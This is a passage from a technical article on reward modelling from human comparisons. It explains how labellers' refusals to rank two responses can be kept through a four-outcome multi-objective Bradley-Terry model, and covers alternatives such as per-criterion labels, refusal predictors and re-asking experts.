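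One view is that this is unavoidable, since a policy has to do something. Even asking a question or staying silent is a choice among the alternatives. If the labeller prefers neither A+ nor B to the other, they have no grounds to complain about either choice. Any score that respects all the strict preferences leads the policy to an undominated option, meaning one to which the labeller prefers no available alternative.

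A fixed ranking also protects an agent from a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. It might trade A+ for B and then B for A, ending up worse off without making a trade it disliked. A complete ranking prevents this, but so does a rule against accepting anything worse than an option the agent has already given up.

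Nielsen and Rigotti's results give this view some support. They think forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple decisions, because few comparisons are affected. But the argument that the policy picks an undominated option holds only if the scores match every strict preference. If tie labels give A a higher score than A+, the policy may choose A even though everyone prefers A+.

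The other view is that the refusal to rank the options was information, and should have changed the decision or prompted a question. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) gives an example in which three people decide whether to plant trees or build a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora find the two equally good. If Basel and Cora must each pick one option and both pick the playground, it wins two votes to one, even though the trees would have been better for Anna and no worse for the others.

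In Gerasimou's example, Basel and Cora are indifferent. If they were undecided instead, planting trees would no longer be clearly harmless to them, so the three would have a reason to talk before building anything. An observer who records both indifference and indecision as ties would miss that reason.

People often put off a decision when they cannot rank the options. Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) found in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* that incomplete but transitive preferences explained the behaviour of many of their subjects better than standard rational choice did. In the model they used, a person chooses an option if they prefer it to all the others and defers otherwise.

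A language model could do something similar by asking the novelist whether they want detailed criticism or encouragement. The novelist may know the answer even though the labeller, judging for a stranger, did not. The model could also look for a response that is both accurate and kind, which both of the labeller's utility functions might rank above A+ and B. Developers could use labellers' refusals to rank to find where such questions or new responses are worth the effort.

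But users would soon tire of a model that asked a question before every answer, and a self-driving car has no time mid-manoeuvre to ask its passenger how to trade speed against safety. If a labeller declined to compare two options only because a pendulum was off the screen, the refusal is also a poor reason to ask about someone's values.

Developers do not have to settle the ranking during training just because the policy will later have to act. A policy that has to choose between A+ and B could follow a default, choose at random or use the user's stated priorities. But it can treat unranked pairs differently from ranked ones only if training preserves the distinction, which a single score does not do.

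## Models that keep incomparable answers

A reward model can learn from incomparable answers, instead of discarding them, only if it predicts when labellers will give them. Drago and colleagues proposed such a model in July 2026 (revised in October). Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model has four outcomes: the labeller prefers the first item, prefers the second, calls a tie, or declines to choose because each item is better in a different way. The model gives each item d scores, called components, instead of one. In the novel example, d would be 2, with one component for honesty and one for kindness.

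In a 2022 review, Youssef Abdelkareem, Shady Shehata and Fakhri Karray called incomparable answers an open problem and suggested using them to learn a range of policies that balance the criteria differently.

### What the four probabilities must do

For each component, take the first item's score minus the second's. Drago and colleagues require the following of any model with two or more components:

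- If the first item leads by the same amount on every component, "first preferred" becomes the most likely answer as the lead grows.
- If the second item leads in this way, "second preferred" does.
- As all the differences shrink to zero, a tie becomes the most likely answer.
- If the differences are equal in size but some favour each item, "can't compare" becomes the most likely answer as they grow.

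With two components, the last requirement covers differences such as (5, −5). With three, it also covers (5, 5, −5), where the first item scores higher on two of the three components. This case is more debatable, since many people would probably choose the first item.

### From differences to probabilities

The model gives each answer a score, and the answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Write S for the sum of the differences and D for their spread, the square root of the summed squared deviations from their average. The scores are:

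- first item preferred: S/2
- second item preferred: −S/2
- tie: α
- can't compare: γD + β

D is zero when an item leads by the same amount on every component, and it grows as the differences become more unequal. The parameter γ controls how much D raises the chance that labellers decline to compare, and β (unrelated to the β in DPO) is their tendency to decline regardless of the pair. If α > 0 and β ≤ 0, a tie is the most likely answer for two equal items.

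If the first item scores 3 points higher than the second on honesty and 1 point lower on kindness, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, then S is 2. The average difference is 1, so the deviations are 2 and −2, and D is √8, or about 2.83.

| Answer | Score | Exponential of score | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First preferred | 1 | 2.72 | 12% |
| Second preferred | −1 | 0.37 | 2% |
| Tie | 1 | 2.72 | 12% |
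| Can't compare | 2.83 | 16.92 | 74% |

A γ of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple but is too high for two components. If the first item leads by 10 on honesty and 1 on kindness, the model still gives "can't compare" a 70% chance, because D measures how unequal the leads are even when they all favour the same item. Drago and colleagues show that with two components and γ below 0.71, a strict preference is always more likely than a refusal when one item is at least as good on both components and better on one. With γ at 0.5, the model gives the first item a 90% chance of being preferred, and the refusal rate in the table falls from 74% to 41%.

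With four or more components, no γ works. If the differences are (x, x, x, −x), S/2 is x and D is 1.73x, so γ must be above 0.577 for refusals to become the most likely answer as x grows. If they are (x, 0, 0, 0), S/2 is 0.5x and D is 0.87x, so γ must be below 0.577 for a strict preference to stay more likely than a refusal.

The model can represent the three responses about the novel, which no single score could. In the table below, the components are the two utilities from that example, and γ = 0.5.

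| Pair | Differences | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Can't compare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A+ and A | (0.1, 0.1) | 19% | 16% | 47% | 17% |
| A and B | (2, −2) | 11% | 11% | 31% | 47% |
| A+ and B | (2.1, −1.9) | 12% | 10% | 31% | 47% |

Correcting the spelling mistake in A barely changes how often people decline to compare it with B, which is the pattern the small-improvement argument describes. The 17% refusal rate for A+ and A comes from setting β to 0, and a lower β would reduce it.

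The formula broadly fits psychological experiments on putting off decisions. Drago and colleagues report that Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that people defer more when options conflict, and that Ravi Dhar found in 1997 that they also defer more when options are similarly attractive. In the model, refusals rise with the spread D and, for a given spread, are most common when the totals are equal.

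### The trade-off hidden in the strict answers

Now suppose a developer keeps only the strict preferences and fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to them. Ties and refusals drop out of the probability, which leaves:

P(first preferred, given a strict answer) = exp(S/2) / (exp(S/2) + exp(−S/2)) = σ(S)

In the example with differences of 3 and −1, this is σ(2), or 88%. S is the first item's total over all components minus the second's, so with enough data the Bradley-Terry score of each item is the sum of its components. The reward then weights honesty and kindness equally, although the labeller declined to weigh one against the other 74% of the time. The equal weighting comes from the 14% of answers that named a winner.

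A policy trained on this reward treats a conflict the same as a clear improvement. Differences of (1, 1) and (3, −1) both add up to 2, so the Bradley-Terry forecast is 88% for both pairs. But with the same settings, people decline to compare the (1, 1) pair only 15% of the time. With a weight of 0.1 on the penalty for leaving the reference model, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the better-scoring item by about 485 million in both cases.

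Discarding refusals does not bias the total here, unlike in the earlier example of experts and novices, because refusals remove the same proportion of answers from each side. But the developer loses D, the only evidence of how much the criteria conflict.

If the developer discards "can't compare" answers but keeps ties, the probabilities of the remaining answers are exactly those of Davidson's model, with a score gap of S and ν = exp(α). When the reward has a single component, S is the ordinary score gap and D is always zero. Labellers then answer "can't compare" in a fixed proportion to "tie", so discarding those answers loses no information about the reward's structure.

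Drago and colleagues compare the equal weighting with a result by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2024). When answers depend on information missing from the predictor's input, such as who the labeller is or which criterion they applied, Bradley-Terry training combines the different views by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. As with equal weighting, the predictor learns a compromise that no labeller chose.

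### Why the loss has more than one valley

A loss is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Gradient descent on such a loss cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one. The Bradley-Terry losses on strict answers and ties are convex in the score gap. Drago and colleagues prove that no model meeting their requirements can have a convex loss for all four answers.

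The proof follows the differences (x, −x) from one extreme to the other and supposes that all four losses are convex:

1. "Can't compare" is the most likely of four answers at both extremes, so its probability there settles above 1/4 and its loss levels off. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat, so the probability is the same all along the line.
2. In the middle, where x is zero, a tie has to be more likely still. Two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so "can't compare" must stay below 1/2.
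3. Ties must disappear at the extremes. If their probability settled above zero at one end, convexity would make ties at least as likely there as in the middle, yet they have to be less likely than "can't compare" at the end and more likely in the middle.
4. The two strict answers therefore share more than half the probability at each extreme. Neither can be as likely as "can't compare", which is below half, so both keep some probability, and their losses must be flat too.
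5. If those three probabilities never change, neither does the probability of a tie. It is zero at the extremes, so it is also zero in the middle, where it was supposed to be the highest.

In the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model, only refusals cause the problem. With γ at 0.5, the loss on a refusal is 0.45 when the score differences on the two criteria are (3, −3) or (−3, 3), but 1.74 at the midpoint, (0, 0). The loss is low on both sides because a refusal does not reveal which item is better on which criterion, so either explanation fits. Training can settle on one explanation for some pairs and the opposite one for similar pairs, and then be unable to reach a consistent explanation without first increasing the loss.

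This affects how far more data can help. For scores that are weighted sums of k known features, Drago and colleagues bound the distance between the true and learned answer probabilities, measured by KL divergence. If training finds the lowest point, the bound is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to:

d^(3/2) × k / √N

N is the number of answers, so quadrupling it halves the bound. If training stops around a different local minimum, the bound gains a term proportional to the share of refusals, and this term does not shrink as N grows. With two components, the extra error comes only from refusals where the learned scores put the wrong item ahead on a criterion. If people do not follow the model at all, the bound also includes the distance between their real answers and the closest version of the model.

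With two components, one can find the lowest point by solving a separate convex problem for each consistent way of assigning directions to the refusals. The number of problems grows very quickly with the number of features. With 100 refusals and two features there are at most 100 problems, but with 1,000 refusals and 25 features there could be about 10^48. Drago and colleagues leave an efficient method for three components as an open problem.

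A neural network's loss has many local minima even when the network trains only on strict answers, and training usually reaches a good one. "Can't compare" answers might therefore cause less trouble in practice than the theory suggests, but the paper does not test the model on a neural reward predictor.

### What the components mean

The predicted probabilities depend only on S and γD, so the answers cannot be used to separate γ from the size of the conflict. Differences of (3, −1) with γ = 1 give the same four probabilities as (5, −3) with γ = 0.5. So do differences of (2, 0) with γ = 2, where the first item is not worse on either component. The developer therefore has to fix γ, and that choice determines how much conflict the learned components contain.

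Drago and colleagues prove that, once γ is fixed, sufficiently varied comparisons identify the total reward up to the usual arbitrary offset, whatever the number of components. With k features, the comparisons must include at least k(k + 1)/2 different feature differences, or 325 for 25 features. Some pairs must also differ in the same direction by different amounts. Without such pairs, a labeller who often declines in general could not be told apart from one who declines because of conflict.

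With two components, the answers don't determine which is which, so someone has to inspect the learned scores to work out that one of them tracks honesty. With three or more, infinitely many sets of components fit equally well. For example, differences of (2, −1, −1) between two items have the same sum and spread as (1.73, 0, −1.73), but the first item is worse on two criteria in the first case and on one in the second. The sum and spread are only two numbers per pair, too few to separate many criteria, and Drago and colleagues conjecture that having four possible answers limits how many components anyone can recover.

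Developers must also choose d before training, although labellers may not know how many criteria they are using. If d is too small, the model combines several conflicts into one. If it is too large, the extra components may be meaningless.

The paper's only experiment illustrates these limits on a five-by-five grid. A program simulated the labeller by sampling answers from the model itself, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, and the learner was given the correct γ. In each of ten runs, the learner trained on 5,000 comparisons of 20-step paths. With two goals, reaching a corner and reaching the top row, it recovered the corner reward almost exactly and the top-row reward up to a constant. When avoiding obstacles was added as a third goal, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two components, and the top-row component also rewarded the corner.

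The experiment shows that the method can recover a reward when its assumptions hold. It used no human labellers and did not compare the method with discarding "can't compare" answers, so it provides no evidence about how people decline to compare or whether keeping those answers improves a policy.

### Choosing a policy from several scores

Reinforcement learning still needs a single reward, so the developer has to weight the components. With equal weights, every learned reward that fits the answers perfectly gives the same best policies. Other weights can produce other undominated (Pareto optimal) policies. With two components, Drago and colleagues' method finds only undominated policies for any weights, as long as γ is not set below its true value.

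Setting γ too high is safe but narrows the range of weightings available. If γ is twice its true value, putting all the weight on one learned component is equivalent to weighting the true components 75% and 25%. Setting γ too low is more dangerous because it can reward the policy for doing worse on one criterion. At half the true value, the same choice is equivalent to weights of 150% and −50%.

With three components, the guarantee holds for weights close enough to equal, such as 60%, 20% and 20%, but not for 80%, 10% and 10%. When the weights are too unequal, another policy might be better on all three components, but by no more than a quarter of the largest range that any component has across policies. These results assume that the model has learned the answer probabilities exactly. With limited data, part of the corresponding bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of answers,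 so halving that part requires 16 times as many answers. The bound also has an extra term for refusals, which remains if training stops at the wrong local minimum.

Weighted sums can also miss sensible compromises. In the novel example, A scores 3 on honesty and 1 on kindness, and B scores 1 and 3. Neither beats a response that scores 1.9 on both components, but no weighting makes that response the best of the three. A policy that picks A or B with equal probability has a higher average, 2 on both components, but each novelist still gets one of the two extreme responses.

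A developer can use the model to see that honesty and kindness conflict, but no theorem determines how to weight them. Someone must still choose the weights or let users set them. In 2019, Runzhe Yang, Xingyuan Sun and Karthik Narasimhan described how to train a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so a user could change them without retraining.

The model suits refusals that come from conflict, which Drago and colleagues explicitly distinguish from abstaining out of uncertainty. It would misrepresent a refusal made because a pendulum was off the screen. To fit that refusal, training would have to score one clip higher on one component and the other clip higher on another, even though the labeller had no such conflict. Giving more weight to one of those components might then produce a policy that drives off the screen.

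### Separate labels for each criterion

Developers who can name the criteria could ask labellers about each one directly. Drago and colleagues cite several projects that do this. Safe RLHF, by Josef Dai and colleagues (2024), collects one preference for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues (2023) collect separate feedback on different categories of error, and HelpSteer2-Preference (2025), an earlier Nvidia dataset, combines ratings on several attributes with preferences.

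If asked separately about honesty and kindness, a labeller who cannot rank the two responses about the novel could easily say that A is more honest and B is kinder. The developer can then train an ordinary Bradley-Terry predictor on the answers to each question. The losses stay convex in each score gap, each component has a name, and there can be more than three components. The answers to two three-option questions can also carry up to 3.2 bits, compared with 2 bits for one four-option question.

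Asking a separate question about each criterion makes more work for labellers, and the list of criteria may leave something out. It also doesn't help labellers who lack the knowledge to answer. For example, a non-programmer who can't compare two functions also can't say which is more correct.

Separate labels do not settle the trade-off between criteria, but developers can settle it with a rule. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares responses on four criteria in a fixed order: whether the response attempts an answer, whether the retrieved text supports it, whether it is correct, and whether it is complete. The first criterion on which two responses differ decides the winner. When the retrieved text cannot answer the question, the rule considers only whether each response declines to answer. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner. The developers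 discarded the rest, which were ties.

Under this rule, a response with full support in the text beats one without it, even if the other is much more complete. If each criterion is simply met or not met, a single score with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 gives the same order, because each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. Every pair can be compared only because the developers chose the priorities in advance. Fixing priorities this way is reasonable in law, where an unsupported claim can be damaging, but much harder to justify when weighing honesty against kindness.

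Separate ratings can also support an overall preference score. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines a Bradley-Terry score with scores for several objectives, and argues that accurate ratings lead to accurate preference forecasts. The slope of the logistic function σ is at most 1/4, so an error of 0.2 in the difference between two ratings changes the forecast by at most 5 percentage points. This applies only to forecasts of which answer wins, which can be accurate for labellers who choose while leaving out those who decline.

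Ni Mu, Yao Luan and Qing-Shan Jia (2025) give labellers a set of weights with each pair, for example 70% speed and 30% safety, and ask which item is better under those weights. This supplies the weights, which the four-answer model cannot identify. But Drago and colleagues object that labellers must put numbers on both criteria and combine them, which is difficult for the same reason as the original choice.

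### Predicting when people will decline

A simpler option is to train a second model on the pair to predict the probability q that the labeller declines, and leave the reward predictor as it is. Ignoring ties, the loss on one record is then:

- declined: −log q
- first item preferred: −log(1 − q) − log σ(Δ)
- second item preferred: −log(1 − q) − log σ(−Δ)

The terms that contain Δ are the same as when developers discard the refusals, so the learned reward doesn't change if separate networks compute q and Δ. In the worked example, the two networks could learn a 74% chance of a refusal and an 88% chance that a strict answer favours the first item, without assuming any components. They would fit the data about as well as the four-answer model, but they would not provide separate scores to reweight.

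The developer gets a warning where the reward has little support. If the reward predictor strongly prefers one response and q is high, the developer could send the pair to an expert or have the language model ask the user what they want. CLARIFY's second network makes a similar prediction, but Mu and colleagues used it to choose questions rather than to flag where the reward has little support.

This approach works for both kinds of refusal but cannot distinguish them from the pair alone. Including information about the labeller would help. If novices decline to compare a programming pair and software engineers do not, the novices probably lack the expertise to judge it. If everyone declines, the criteria may conflict, or the clip may not show enough.

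Such a network can also be wrong about unfamiliar pairs. If labellers found the poems in the training data easy to compare, the network might predict a low refusal rate q for two legal contracts because the data contains no examples of labellers struggling to compare contracts. A low predicted q is therefore only useful for pairs that resemble those in the training data.

### Asking again

When labellers answer "can't compare" because they cannot judge the pair, the developer can show them more information or pass the pair to someone better informed. The new answer is a strict preference or a tie, so the reward predictor and its loss stay the same.

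The extra cost depends mostly on how often labellers decline to compare. If 10% of pairs go to an expert who costs five times as much per answer, the total labelling bill rises by half. It would be cheaper to ask for a reason when a labeller declines, with separate buttons for "I can't see enough", "I don't know enough" and "each is better in a different way". Then only pairs marked with one of the first two reasons need a second review, and the developer can ask about individual criteria for the rest.

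More information is less likely to help people who are unsure of their own tastes, as most were in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiments. An expert may also decline to choose because they are unsure of their tastes. A developer who keeps asking until somebody chooses will record the view of whoever was most willing to answer.

Context about the user can make the answers comparable. A labeller who learns that the novelist has asked for blunt criticism may now clearly prefer A. The developer should store that answer with the added context, because it belongs to a different prompt. Storing it under the original prompt would teach the predictor to favour blunt criticism even for novelists who never asked for it.
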